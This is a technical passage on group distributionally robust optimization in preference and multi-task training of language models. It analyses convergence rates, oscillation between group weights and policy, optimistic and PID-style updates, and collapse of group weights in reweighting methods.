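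Equal sampling is still inefficient when there are many groups, because its multiplier of K inflates the noise and the number of draws needed for an error of ε grows as K². Two other schemes avoid this. One scores every group at each step. The other draws a single group with probability equal to its weight, so the policy gradient needs no multiplier. It divides the group's loss by that probability when updating the weights. This division can make the weights jump sharply, since a group with a weight of 0.01 has its loss multiplied by 100. Zhang, Bai and colleagues add a small constant to the divisor, which limits the jumps but introduces a slight bias.

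| Sampling scheme | Draws per step | Error after T steps | Draws for an error of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, equal probability | 1 | K · √(log K / T) | K² · log K / ε² |
| Every group | K | √(log K / T) | K · log K / ε² |
| One group, probability equal to its weight | 1 | √(K · log K / T) | K · log K / ε² |
| Limit for any method | 1 | √(K / T) | K / ε² |

The table omits constant factors and assumes convex losses. Soma and colleagues proved the limit in the last row, and an example shows the idea behind it. Telling a group with an average loss of 0.55 from one with 0.50 takes on the order of 1/0.05² = 400 draws. If T draws cover K groups, some group gets only about T/K of them, and that may be the group with the higher loss. The number of draws must therefore grow in proportion to K.

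Soma and colleagues also tested the rates on linear models. With six groups of census respondents, defined by race and sex, the error fell roughly as T^(−1/2) for both their own algorithms and the equal-sampling algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues. On artificial data with 10, 50 and 100 groups, the advantage of their algorithms over equal sampling grew with the number of groups, as the theory predicts.

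Zhang, Bai and colleagues point out and repair gaps in some of the original proofs. Soma and colleagues compared the trained model with alternatives fixed before the run, but which group is worst for the final model depends on how the run went. *On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) reused one batch of examples for several steps. By the later steps, the model depended on those examples, so the losses on them were no longer unbiased estimates of the group losses. Haghtalab and colleagues have since changed their algorithm.

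Preference training also reuses examples, usually by making several passes over the same pairs. Proposition 3 still holds despite this reuse, but only because it concerns the loss on the pairs in the dataset. It gives no guarantee about new pairs from the same groups.

For new data, the number of examples needed depends on whether the developer can choose what to collect. Let d measure the complexity of the model class, so that learning one group to within an error of ε takes about d/ε² examples. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) compares two ways of learning K groups with one classifier. If the developer fixes the number of examples per group in advance, the best known methods need about dK/ε² in total. If the developer can ask for more examples from whichever group needs them, (d + K)/ε² is enough. With d = 1,000 and 20 groups, the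 totals are 20,000/ε² and 1,020/ε².

One of their constructions shows where the saving comes from. Of 100 groups, one needs d examples, ten need d/10 and the other 89 need d/100, but the developer doesn't know which is which. Collecting all the examples at once therefore requires d from every group, or 100d in total. Over three rounds, the developer can instead take d/100 from all 100 groups, d/10 from the 11 that are still unsolved, and d from the last one, for a total of 3.1d.

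One classifier can be perfect for all 100 of those groups, but not for groups that want opposite answers. When no classifier is perfect for every group, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao show that roughly √K rounds are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier methods needed more rounds as the target error shrank.

Reweighting a fixed dataset does not produce this saving. Raising the weight of the 309 Chinese pairs in the survey data makes the policy fit those pairs more closely, but it adds no information about what people in China prefer. Getting the saving would require using the group weights to guide which new comparisons are collected.

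Zhang, Bai and colleagues partly address the case where groups have fixed, unequal amounts of data. They take larger batches from larger groups and scale each group's loss, which gives each group its own convergence rate. For a group with n examples, the error falls roughly as 1/√n, unless the group is far larger than the smallest one. But the scaling changes the objective, so the result is no longer the plain worst-group solution.

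### Without convexity

The proof uses convexity to show that gradient descent has low regret and, in step 1, to bound the loss of the average model by the average of the losses. For a log-linear (last-layer) policy, the margin h is linear in the parameters. The DPO and IPO losses are convex in h, so they are also convex in the parameters.

The guarantee for the averaged model no longer holds once a second layer is trained. Suppose the margin in the two-group example is the product of two parameters, t = u · v. The models (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5) both give t = −0.5, the worst-group solution. Their average is (0, 0), where t = 0 and B's loss is 3. A single run is unlikely to reach both models, because it would have to pass through worse ones between them, but the proof does not rule this out.

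One way around step 1 is to keep all the visited models and pick one at random for each user. Each group's expected loss is then exactly its average over the run. If t alternates between −0.3 and −0.7, both groups have an expected loss of 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the averaged model. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao choose among classifiers at random in this way and reach a worst-group error within ε of the best possible. For a single fixed classifier, they guarantee only twice the best error plus ε. The approach still needs low policy regret, which no theorem guarantees for gradient descent on a large network.

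Recent work has mostly kept the convexity assumption. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) relies on it to bound the policy's regret. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) proves a 1/√T rate by holding the model's learned features fixed, and presents this as an idealised case that does not cover training the whole network.

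Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty when the groups change during training, because the proof above assumes that each group keeps the same loss function. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort mathematics problems into groups by how often the current model solves them. A problem moves to another group as the model improves, so a group's loss can change even when the model's answers to each problem do not.

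General results for non-convex games guarantee only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is too weak to ensure that even a single neuron has learned anything useful. In the two-parameter example, the gradient at (0, 0) is zero under any group weights, yet B's loss is 3. This point satisfies the guarantee, although noise would probably push training away from it.

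Another line of analysis examines how well the weights keep up with changes in the policy. A lemma in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) bounds how far the weighted loss falls short of the worst-case loss, averaged over a long run without noise. When its two main terms are balanced, the bound is proportional to the square root of the policy step, so cutting the step to a quarter halves the bound. A smaller step tightens the bound because the policy moves less at each update, which leaves the weights less change to follow.

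Cao and colleagues prove more than convergence to a stationary point, but only for a single neuron. The neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The labels can contain arbitrary errors, but the inputs must rarely take extreme values, and in every group they must vary in all directions, even among the examples that activate the neuron strongly. With about Kd/ε² examples, where d is now the number of inputs, their algorithm finds a neuron whose loss is at most a constant C times the lowest achievable worst-group loss, plus ε. They measure that neuron's loss under the group weights least favourable to the best neuron, but other weights may be less favourable to the neuron the algorithm returns.

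The constant C is larger than 1, and no efficient algorithm can reduce it to 1 in this setting, even with a single group. C matters much more when groups disagree than when some neuron fits every group almost perfectly, because a multiple of a tiny loss is still tiny. In the two-group example, where the groups disagree, the best worst-group loss is 2.25, so a guarantee with C = 2 would allow a loss of 4.5, which is worse than the 3 that equal weights already achieve.

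### The model that training returns

Proposition 3 concerns the average iterate, but Algorithm 1 returns the final parameters, so the proposition does not cover the returned model even for convex losses. Soma and colleagues return the average iterate and measured its convergence in their experiments. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also return the average.

A smaller mismatch is in the order of the updates. The policy step in the proof uses the weights from before the current draw, whereas Algorithm 1 first raises the drawn group's weight, so each policy step leans slightly towards that group. At the start of the survey experiment the extra weight is at most about 1%, and a smaller weight step reduces it.

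A developer could instead return the average by keeping one extra copy of the parameters and updating it at each step. Proposition 3 would then apply to a last-layer policy, apart from the small mismatch in update order. For a fully trained network, neither the average nor the last iterate has such a guarantee. Even in simple convex games, the last iterate can keep circling the solution or move away from it.

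## Oscillation: weights and policy chasing each other

The last iterate can circle because multiplicative weights are slow to change direction. When two groups reach equal losses, the group that previously had the higher loss still has extra weight, so the policy continues to favor it and overshoots the point where the losses are equal.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, and the first group's loss stays 1 higher than the second's for 500 steps. With a weight step of 0.01, the first group's weight grows relative to the second's by a factor of exp(0.01 × 500) = e⁵, or about 148, which gives it 99.3% of the total. If the gap then reverses and stays at 1, the weights take another 500 steps to become equal again. After 250 of those steps, the first group still has 92% of the weight, even though it has had the lower loss throughout them. If the reversed gap were only 0.25, the weights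 would take 2,000 steps to become equal.

### When the swings die out

The two-group example shows when this overshoot fades and when it grows. With c = 0, the losses are (t − 1)² for A and (t + 1)² for B, and the worst-group solution is t = 0 with equal weights. Here s is the policy step, h is the weight step (the first section used h for a margin), and w is the logarithm of the ratio of A's weight to B's.

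The weight update adds h times the difference in losses to w. That difference is (t − 1)² − (t + 1)² = −4t, so

w changes by −4ht.

The slope of the weighted loss is 2(t − (w_A − w_B)). Near balance, w_A − w_B is about w/2, so gradient descent on the policy gives

t changes by −s(2t − w).

If both updates use the values from the previous step, the behaviour follows from looking for solutions in which t and w are both multiplied by the same number λ at every step. This requires (λ − 1 + 2s)t = sw and (λ − 1)w = −4ht. Combining the two gives

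(λ − 1)(λ − 1 + 2s) + 4hs = 0, so λ = 1 − s ± √(s² − 4hs).

For small policy steps there are three cases:

- If h is at most s/4, both values of λ are real and lie between 0 and 1. The policy approaches balance smoothly.
- If h is between s/4 and 1/2, the values are complex, which means that t and w swing. The swings change in size by a factor of √(1 − 2s + 4hs) per step, which is below 1, so they die out.
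- If h is above 1/2, that factor exceeds 1 and the swings grow.

The term −2s comes from the curvature of the losses, which pulls the policy back towards the best response to the current weights. The term 4hs appears because the policy and the weights are each updated using slightly outdated information about the other.

Updating the weights first and letting the policy step use the new weights removes the second effect. The policy then changes by −s(2t − w + 4ht), and the equation becomes

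λ² − (2 − 2s − 4hs)λ + 1 − 2s = 0.

The product of the two roots is now 1 − 2s for any weight step. As long as the roots are complex, the swings shrink by a factor of √(1 − 2s) per step. Stability ends only when one root reaches −1. Putting λ = −1 into the equation gives 4 − 4s − 4hs = 0, so the stability limit is h = (1 − s)/s.

With s = 0.1, the limit rises from 0.5 to 9. The table shows how a small departure from balance changes over ten steps. Where the system oscillates, the figures give the amplitude.

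| Weight step h | Both updates use old values | Weights first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Smooth, falls to 80% | Smooth, falls to 80% |
| 0.1 | Swings, falls to 42% | Swings, falls to 33% |
| 0.5 | Swings, stays the same | Swings, falls to 33% |
| 1 | Swings, grows 2.5-fold | Swings, falls to 33% |
| 10 | Swings, grows about 2,500-fold | Flips sign each step, grows about 250-fold |

The algorithms of Sagawa and colleagues and of Ramesh and colleagues both update the weights first. This takes no extra computation, because the program needs to compute each loss only once in either order. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) make this point about a closely related problem in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*.

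The calculation holds only near balance. Further out, the weights approach 0 and 1, and the policy's target, w_A − w_B, stays between −1 and 1. Growing swings in t therefore level off at a finite size.

Hard switching also produces swings, but their size depends only on the policy step. In this example, t can alternate between s/(1 − s) and −s/(1 − s). With s = 0.1, these values are ±0.11, and the worst-group loss at either value is 1.23, compared with 1 at balance.

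The limits on the weight step depend on the scale of the losses. With KL strength β, IPO's target margin of 1/(2β) multiplies the 4hs term by 1/(4β²), and the limit for updates that use old values becomes h = 2β². At β = 0.01, this limit is 0.0002. Ramesh and colleagues used a weight step 400 times smaller than that in their five-country survey experiment, so growing swings of this kind are unlikely there.

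### Scores that arrive late

The weights often respond to scores that are several steps old. A program may evaluate the groups only at intervals, for example, or average their scores over recent steps. If the weight update uses the margin from d steps earlier, the equation becomes

(λ − 1)(λ − 1 + 2s) + 4hs · λ^(−d) = 0.

The swings neither grow nor shrink when λ has size 1, which means λ = e^(iθ), where θ is the angle the cycle advances per step. For s = h = 0.1, the sizes of the two sides match when

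2 sin(θ/2) · √(0.04 + 3.2 sin²(θ/2)) = 0.04,

which gives θ ≈ 0.162, or one cycle every 39 steps. The angles must match as well. The two factors contribute about 1.65 and 0.71 radians, the delay contributes dθ, and the total has to be π. Hence d = (3.14 − 1.65 − 0.71)/0.162 ≈ 4.8. With a delay of four steps the swings still die out, and with a delay of five they grow.

Longer delays require smaller weight steps. With s = 0.1, the limit on h falls from 0.5 without delay to about 0.057 with a delay of ten steps and about 0.014 with a delay of 50. Updating the weights first allows exactly one more step of delay, because updating both the weights and the policy from old values is equivalent to updating the weights first with scores that are one step late.

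### Losses without curvature

Without curvature in the losses, nothing damps the cycle. Suppose the two losses are straight lines with the same slopes at t = 0, 1 − 2t for A and 1 + 2t for B. The weight update stays the same, but the policy now changes by sw, without the term −2st that pulled it back. If both updates use old values, the size of λ is √(1 + 4hs), which is above 1 for any step sizes. With s = h = 0.1, the swings grow by 2% per step and nearly double over each cycle of 32 steps. Updating the weights first makes the product of the roots 1, so the swings keep their size.

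Losses are linear when a policy maximises expected reward with no KL penalty. Suppose the policy gives the faith-based answer with probability p, and each group values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. The group rewards are then p and 1 − p, both linear in p. A KL penalty adds curvature, as does IPO's squared loss.

DPO has some curvature, but less at small β. For a single disputed pair, the same calculation gives a curvature of β²/4 at zero margin, compared with 2 for IPO. With β = 0.1 and s = h = 0.1, a cycle takes about 1,260 steps and the swing shrinks by only 13%. In the IPO example with the same step sizes, a cycle takes 33 steps and the swing shrinks by 94%. A developer would probably choose a larger policy step for DPO, which would speed up the damping.

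Theorists have studied the undamped case most closely. In the usual setting, each player divides its probability among a few options, the payoff is linear in both players' choices, and both use multiplicative weights. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that if the equilibrium gives every option a positive probability, play moves away from it towards the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero. This happens even if the players use different or decreasing step sizes.

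In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung (2018) independently proved the result for any constant step size up to 1/4. For small enough steps and a unique equilibrium of this kind, at least two of the probabilities fall arbitrarily close to zero and recover infinitely often. If one of them is a group's weight, that group barely affects training for long stretches before its weight recovers. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows the same movement towards the boundary when players update from sampled play, and *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that extreme play occurs in almost all two-player zero-sum games.

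These results are consistent with the regret bounds, which concern averages. The theorems show that in these games, shrinking the step only slows the last iterate's outward movement and never makes it settle. Preference losses with curvature behave better, and how much better depends on how large the curvature is relative to the weight step and the delay.

### Optimistic updates

One remedy is to extrapolate. An optimistic update replaces the current loss by the current loss plus its latest change, which is twice the current loss minus the previous one:

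w_g ← w_g · exp(η · (2L_g − L_g,previous)), rescaled to sum to one.

In the first round of the example with c = 2, B's loss fell from 3 to 2.96 and A's rose from 1 to 1.04. The optimistic update would use 2.92 for B and 1.08 for A. It would raise B's weight a little less than the plain rule does, because the gap is already closing.

In the straight-line example, this is enough to make the swings die out. If the weights move first and use the optimistic update, the product of the roots falls from 1 to 1 − 4hs. With s = h = 0.1, the swings shrink by 2% per step.

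Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved a general version for zero-sum games with linear payoffs in *Last-Iterate Convergence*. If both players use optimistic multiplicative weights, start from equal probabilities and take small enough constant steps, the last iterate converges to the equilibrium. The theorem requires a unique equilibrium, which almost all such games have, but duplicate groups violate this condition. The proof does not establish how small the steps must be.

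The closest test in preference training is in Li, Ju and Shroff's *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026). They train a model to be helpful subject to a minimum safety score. Instead of group weights, their method uses a Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative weight on the safety requirement that rises while the model violates it. In their smallest example, which has one prompt and two answers, the objective favours the first answer and the constraint caps its probability at 0.3. With a KL strength of 0.05 and both step sizes at 0.6, the plain updates kept oscillating, while the optimistic updates settled.

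Linearising that example shows why the plain version fails. If the weights and the policy both update from old values, the KL penalty adds damping of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 per step. Their interaction adds 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.076 in the other direction, so small swings grow by about 2% per step. They would shrink only if the KL strength exceeded about 0.13.

Li and colleagues also prove that the last iterate of their optimistic method converges. For a policy with trained parameters, the iterate reaches only a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each policy update. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with extrapolation on the multiplier. The plain version ended with worse safety scores, while the optimistic one satisfied the constraint with competitive rewards. They chose large step sizes to make the plain version unstable, so the experiment shows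 that optimism can help when oscillation occurs, but not how often ordinary settings cause it.

Delay can cancel the benefit. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, analysed Matching Pennies, a two-player game in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. They removed the limits on the players' strategies to keep the algebra simple. If feedback arrives m steps late and the update adds n copies of the latest observed payoff as its prediction, the swings grow or shrink at a rate proportional to

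m − n + 1/2.

Plain updates without delay have m = n = 0, so the swings grow. Optimistic updates have n = 1, which makes the growth rate negative, so the swings shrink. However, a one-step delay makes the rate positive again.

Their remedy is to set n = m + 1, which extrapolates further as the delay grows. In their simulations with a delay of ten steps, regret swung widely when the prediction weight was 9 or less and settled when it was 11 or more. The proof needs step sizes (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 times smaller, a factor of 66 for a delay of ten. *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (2026) notes that this method and a later one, which alternates among d + 1 independent copies of the algorithm, both assume a fixed and known delay. It studies delays that vary over time, which are closer to those in training runs that score their groups only at checkpoints.

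### Why optimistic weights can still be slow

Optimistic multiplicative weights still store the whole history of losses. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) constructs a small game in which this history can delay convergence for an arbitrarily long time. The first player chooses between a safe option, with a loss of 0.5 + δ or 0.5 depending on the opponent's move, and a risky one, with a loss of 0 or 1, where δ is a small positive number. At equilibrium, the first player chooses the safe option with probability 1/(1 + δ), or about 99% if δ = 0.01.

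Play starts with equal probabilities and goes through three stages:

1. The opponent moves towards the choice that makes the risky option cost 1, and the first player moves towards the safe option until its probability passes the equilibrium value.
2. The opponent now gains by moving back, but only by about δ per round, so returning takes on the order of 1/δ rounds. All this time the safe option looks better, and the first player's stored lead for it keeps growing.
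3. Once the opponent reaches its equilibrium value, the risky option becomes the better one. The first player still needs on the order of 1/δ rounds to undo the stored lead, and the opponent moves far past the equilibrium in the meantime.

However small δ is, at least one player could still gain a fixed amount by changing its choice after about 1/δ rounds. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent adds its steps directly to the probabilities and cuts them off at 0 and 1, so it discards any lead beyond those limits. Its error falls at least as fast as 1/√T on every game of a given size. Cai and colleagues conjecture that shrinking the steps during training would not fix multiplicative weights. When they tried it, the cycles became smaller but took longer.

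The corresponding case in preference training is a solution that gives one group very little weight. In the two-group example, A's weight at the solution is 1/2 − c/8, so A gets 1.25% of the weight when c = 3.9. Changing w hardly changes the weights there, because nearly all the weight is on B. With s = 0.1 and h = 0.01, a small departure from the solution takes about 700 steps to halve, versus about 30 when c = 0. The loss curvature prevents lasting cycles in both cases, but a developer could easily stop the c = 3.9 run too early.

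Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) explain the general pattern in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* Optimistic updates reduce the distance to equilibrium at every step, but only slightly when the current probabilities are close to zero or one. The worst-case convergence time grows exponentially in 1/δ, where δ now stands for the smallest probability at the equilibrium, and they prove that no analysis can improve on this dependence.

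Their results are better for the best iterate, the best point visited so far. In games with two options per player, the amount the players could gain by deviating falls roughly as 1/√T at the best iterate, whatever the value of δ. The probabilities may still be far from equilibrium. This kind of guarantee is more useful to a developer who cares about the worst-group loss and not about the weights, although it covers only linear payoffs.

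### The weights as a controller

Control engineers see the same oscillation in devices such as thermostats and cruise controls. An integral controller adds up past errors and sets its output from the sum. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that the standard update of a Lagrange multiplier adds up constraint violations in the same way.

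Minimising the largest group loss is equivalent to minimising a ceiling v subject to L_g ≤ v for every group g, where L_g is the group's loss. The group weights are the multipliers on these constraints. In multiplicative weights, the logarithm of each weight is a running sum of the error, which is the difference between the groups' losses.

For small steps, the two updates in the example combine into the equation of a weight on a spring with friction:

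t″ + 2s · t′ + 4hs · t = 0.

Here t′ is the rate of change of the margin and t″ is the rate of change of t′. The friction, 2s, comes from the curvature of the losses, and a larger weight step makes the spring stiffer. Stooke and colleagues give the general form, in which the friction comes from the second derivatives of the objective and the constraint. The equation has no growing solutions, so the growth above h = 1/2 comes from taking discrete steps.

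In training logs, the cycle appears as a weight curve that lags a quarter of a cycle behind the difference in losses. This also follows from the equation, because the weights change fastest when the losses are furthest apart and stop changing when the losses are equal. Stooke and colleagues saw this lag when training simulated robots to reach goals while avoiding hazards.

Their remedy adds a proportional term, so the update responds to the current error as well as to the sum. In the two-group example, this term changes w by a further −4κ times the latest change in t, where κ sets the term's strength. The friction rises from 2s to 2s(1 + 2κ), and setting κ = h gives the optimistic update. In the robot experiments, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high over a wide range of multiplier steps.

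Raising the multiplier step also reduced the swings in the robots' hazard costs. This is consistent with the calculation above because learning to earn more reward kept pushing those costs up, and a larger step resists a steady push better. With a large step, however, the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

Sohrabi and colleagues tested similar controllers on image classifiers that had to switch off most of their internal channels. With a target of 30% active channels in each layer, the ordinary update overshot by 5 to 28 percentage points, depending on the layer. The controller with a proportional term stayed within about two points of the target and reached 86.2% test accuracy, compared with 84.1% for the ordinary update. They also found that applying momentum, a standard way to speed up training, to the multiplier can worsen the overshoot, because it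 raises the multiplier more strongly while the violation is already shrinking.

The proportional term reacts to changes between one measurement and the next, so it amplifies noise, which is a problem for group scores. In a fairness task with ten groups defined by race and gender, the multipliers were unstable until Sohrabi and colleagues applied the term to a long running average of the violations. Training accuracy was then 92.4%, compared with 89% for the ordinary integral update. Both ended with a largest violation of about 1.7%, so the ordinary update was already adequate for the constraints.

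*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a reason to expect the proportional term to work beyond convex problems. It shows that the term has the same effect as adding a squared penalty on the violation to the model's loss, a method with known local convergence guarantees. The penalty supplies the missing curvature. The equivalence requires one ordinary gradient step on the model per multiplier update, so it doesn't cover training that takes many policy steps between weight updates.

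### When a swing matters

Oscillation does little harm if the developer averages the models over whole cycles. Suppose t swings between −0.5 and 0.5 in the example with c = 0. Averaging only over the half-cycle in which t is positive gives a margin of about 0.32 and a worst-group loss of 1.74, compared with 2.25 at the extremes and 1 at balance.

An alternative is to select a checkpoint at which the groups are nearly balanced. The margin passes through zero twice per cycle, so frequent evaluation on held-out data from every group should find one. Resuming training from that checkpoint with its stored group weights would restart the oscillation, because those weights are near an extreme when the losses are equal.

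The danger is greatest when the developer keeps the final model, which Li and colleagues describe as the normal case in safety training. At the extreme of a swing, the margin and the losses briefly stop changing, so training appears to have converged when the worst-group loss is highest. Slow cycles make it easier to mistake oscillation for convergence. With s = h = 0.001, a full cycle takes about 3,600 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps would show only a steady trend. Plotting the weights next to the losses helps. If the losses are equal but the weights are far from their recent average, that suggests the policy is only passing through balance.

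In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from its own answers, so a wide swing can make one group's preferred answer so rare that training hardly ever samples it. Averaging afterwards may not repair this, and raising the group's weight has little immediate effect because few sampled answers can earn the group's reward.

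## Weight collapse and what the other groups lose

A group can also lose nearly all its weight without any oscillation. The weighted loss is linear in the weights, so for a fixed policy it is maximized by putting all the weight on the worst-scoring group, even if that group's loss is only slightly higher than the others. The weights stay spread out only if training the policy equalizes the groups' losses before the weights concentrate. If training can't do this, or takes too long, the weights collapse, meaning that nearly all the weight stays on one group for a long stretch of training.

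In the two-group example with c = 2, the losses meet at t = −0.5 and the weights settle at 1/4 and 3/4. If c = 6 instead, B has six pairs on which its own labels are coin flips, and its loss exceeds A's by 4t + 6. Nothing in training favors a margin below B's target of t = −1, so the gap stays at 2 or more. With a weight step of 0.1, multiplicative weights raise B's weight relative to A's by a factor of at least exp(0.2) per step. Starting from equal weights, A's share drops below 1% within 23 steps. Once the policy has settled, A's share halves every three or four steps. A smaller weight step damps oscillation but only postpones this kind of collapse.

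The two problems can occur together when the weights swing so far that each group in turn holds nearly all the weight. *STaR-DRO* (2026), a paper on another reweighting method, recommends tracking the effective number of groups, exp(−Σ w_g · ln w_g). Three equal weights give 3, while weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.12. A rapid fall in this number suggests that the weight step is too large. The paper also advises starting with a small step, because raising it later is easier than repairing a model after most groups have dropped out of training.

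### Collapse in multi-task reasoning

The clearest example in a language model comes from *Multi-Task GRPO*, which trained Qwen-2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on three kinds of puzzle:

- Countdown: combine three to five whole numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.
- Zebra: work out from written clues which person has which property.
- ARC: infer a rule from three examples of transformed strings and apply it to a new one.

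Under the strict worst-task objective, the weight on the worst task quickly rose towards 1 and stayed there until another task became the worst, and then the weight moved to that task. Countdown, the easiest of the three tasks, had almost no weight after the early steps. Average accuracy ended low, and so did worst-task accuracy, which the objective was meant to raise.

A likely reason is that giving all the weight to one task at a time amounts to training the tasks in sequence. When the same researchers deliberately trained tasks in sequence, accuracy on earlier tasks fell after training moved on. The runs also used no KL penalty, so they lacked one source of the damping described in the previous section.

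Tolerating some inequality does not remove the all-or-nothing behaviour. The paper starts from the softer goal of maximising average reward while keeping any two tasks' rewards within ε of each other. It approximates this goal by penalising the weights by ε times half their total distance from equal weights. For a fixed policy, the best-response weights leave a task its equal share if its reward is within ε of the worst task's, and otherwise move the whole share to the worst task. With rewards of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.6 and ε = 0.1, the weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

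### How a neglected task recovers

*Multi-Task GRPO* stores a logit for each task and updates it by gradient descent on the weighted reward. Write J_k for the reward on task k and J̄ for the average of the rewards under the current weights. With weight step η, the update is

logit_k ← logit_k + η · w_k · (J̄ − J_k).

The method uses rewards here because GRPO's loss can be zero whether every answer to a prompt is right or every answer is wrong. A task with a below-average reward gains weight, but the factor w_k, which multiplicative weights don't have, makes the change small if the task's weight is already small.

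Suppose there are two tasks, and the neglected one starts scoring worse than the other by a constant reward gap Δ. Under multiplicative weights, the log of the ratio of its weight to the other's rises by ηΔ per step. Under the softmax update, this log ratio rises by 2ηΔ · w(1 − w) per step, where w is the neglected task's weight. The table shows how many steps the neglected task needs to regain half the total weight when ηΔ = 0.1.

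| Weight when the task becomes the worst | Multiplicative weights | Softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 66 |
| 1% | 46 | 540 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 5,060 |

The same factor slows the last stage of a collapse, since a task with almost no weight loses the rest very gradually. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, describe the equivalent problem for policies, where an option's logit moves at a rate proportional to its own probability. In one of their examples, with three options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that started with a 1% chance of choosing the best option took over 7,000 iterations to escape from a worse one.

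In the *Multi-Task GRPO* experiments, the effect was probably weaker than the formula implies. The weights were updated with AdamW, which scales each step by the size of recent gradients, so a small but steady gradient can produce a normal step once earlier, larger gradients no longer affect the scaling. AdamW also limits how fast the weights can collapse. In the three-task experiments, the learning rate was 0.025, so each logit moved by roughly 0.025 per step at most. At that rate, the weights of two tasks need about 90 steps to go from equal to a ratio of 99 to 1, an eighth of the 720-step run.

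### Adding recent improvement to the signal

The paper's remedy is to give weight to tasks that have stopped improving as well as to those that score badly. In the weight update, it replaces each task's reward with

s_k = I_k + λ · J_k,

where I_k is the change in the task's GRPO objective over the latest policy update and λ sets the importance of the reward. Tasks with a low s_k gain weight. Suppose one task has a reward of 0.3 and has just improved by 0.05, while another has a reward of 0.5 and has not improved. With λ = 0.2, their signals are 0.11 and 0.10, so the second task gains weight although its reward is higher. With λ = 1.2, the signals are 0.41 and 0.60, and the first task gains.

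The derivation shows why this can prevent collapse. It chooses the weights to minimise

½ ‖Σ w_k · ∇J_k‖² + λ · Σ w_k · J_k,

where ∇J_k is the policy gradient for task k. The second term is the familiar linear one, but the first is quadratic, so the best reply can lie between the extremes. For two tasks whose gradients are perpendicular and have the same length G, the worse task should get a weight of

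1/2 + λΔ/(2G²).

A growing reward gap now raises the weight gradually, and the weight reaches 1 only when λΔ is at least G². At large λ, the rule therefore still approaches strict worst-task training. A task that can't improve also keeps receiving weight, because its I_k stays near zero while the other tasks improve.

Some prompts produce no gradient, so the full method adds a sampler that keeps each task's share of the prompts that do in line with its weight. Its strongest competitor is DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that filters out prompts with no gradient but samples the tasks equally. On the three puzzles, the researchers also tested the reweighting and the sampler separately.

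| Method | Worst-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with reweighting only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with the sampler only | 54.6% | 68.9% |

With both the sampler and reweighting at λ = 0.25, worst-task accuracy was 58.8%. The sampler with equal weights therefore provides most of the improvement over GRPO, and reweighting adds about four points. Without the sampler, reweighting raised worst-task accuracy by 12 points but lowered average accuracy by eight.

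A larger experiment used easy, medium and hard versions of three puzzle families, nine tasks in total. At λ = 1.2, the method reached a worst-task accuracy of 46.3%, 16 points above GRPO and six above DAPO. Average accuracy fell as λ rose, and the gains became concentrated on the hard Zebra puzzles, the lowest-scoring task. At λ = 0.1 and 0.3, the hard tasks improved relative to DAPO and the easy ones got worse. Training on the puzzle families one after another reached at most 41.1% on the worst task.

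The method also worked on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, ARC and science questions. Worst-task accuracy was 37.6% at λ = 0.2, compared with 25.0% for DAPO and 15.0% for GRPO.

The evidence that the improvement signal itself is necessary is weaker. In the run that collapsed, a very weak force pulled the logits back towards zero, which corresponds to equal weights. Making this force a thousand times stronger gave the three-task run about the same worst-task accuracy as the improvement-aware method and a higher average. On nine tasks, the same strength gave lower worst-task accuracy than DAPO, while a weaker setting beat DAPO but not the improvement-aware method at high λ.

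### When losses are not comparable

Speech recognition experiments show in more detail what happens to the neglected groups. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained two multilingual models, MMS and XLS-R, treating each language as a group. They trained each model on five sets of six languages, with an hour of recordings per language, and then repeated two of the sets with more data, for a total of 14 comparisons. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct a transcript, divided by the length of the correct text. This rate can exceed 100%.

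Group DRO raised the average error in all 14 comparisons and the error on the worst language in seven of them. In a run on German, English, Hebrew, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, the weights moved between near 0 and near 1, and for long periods nearly all the weight was on one language.

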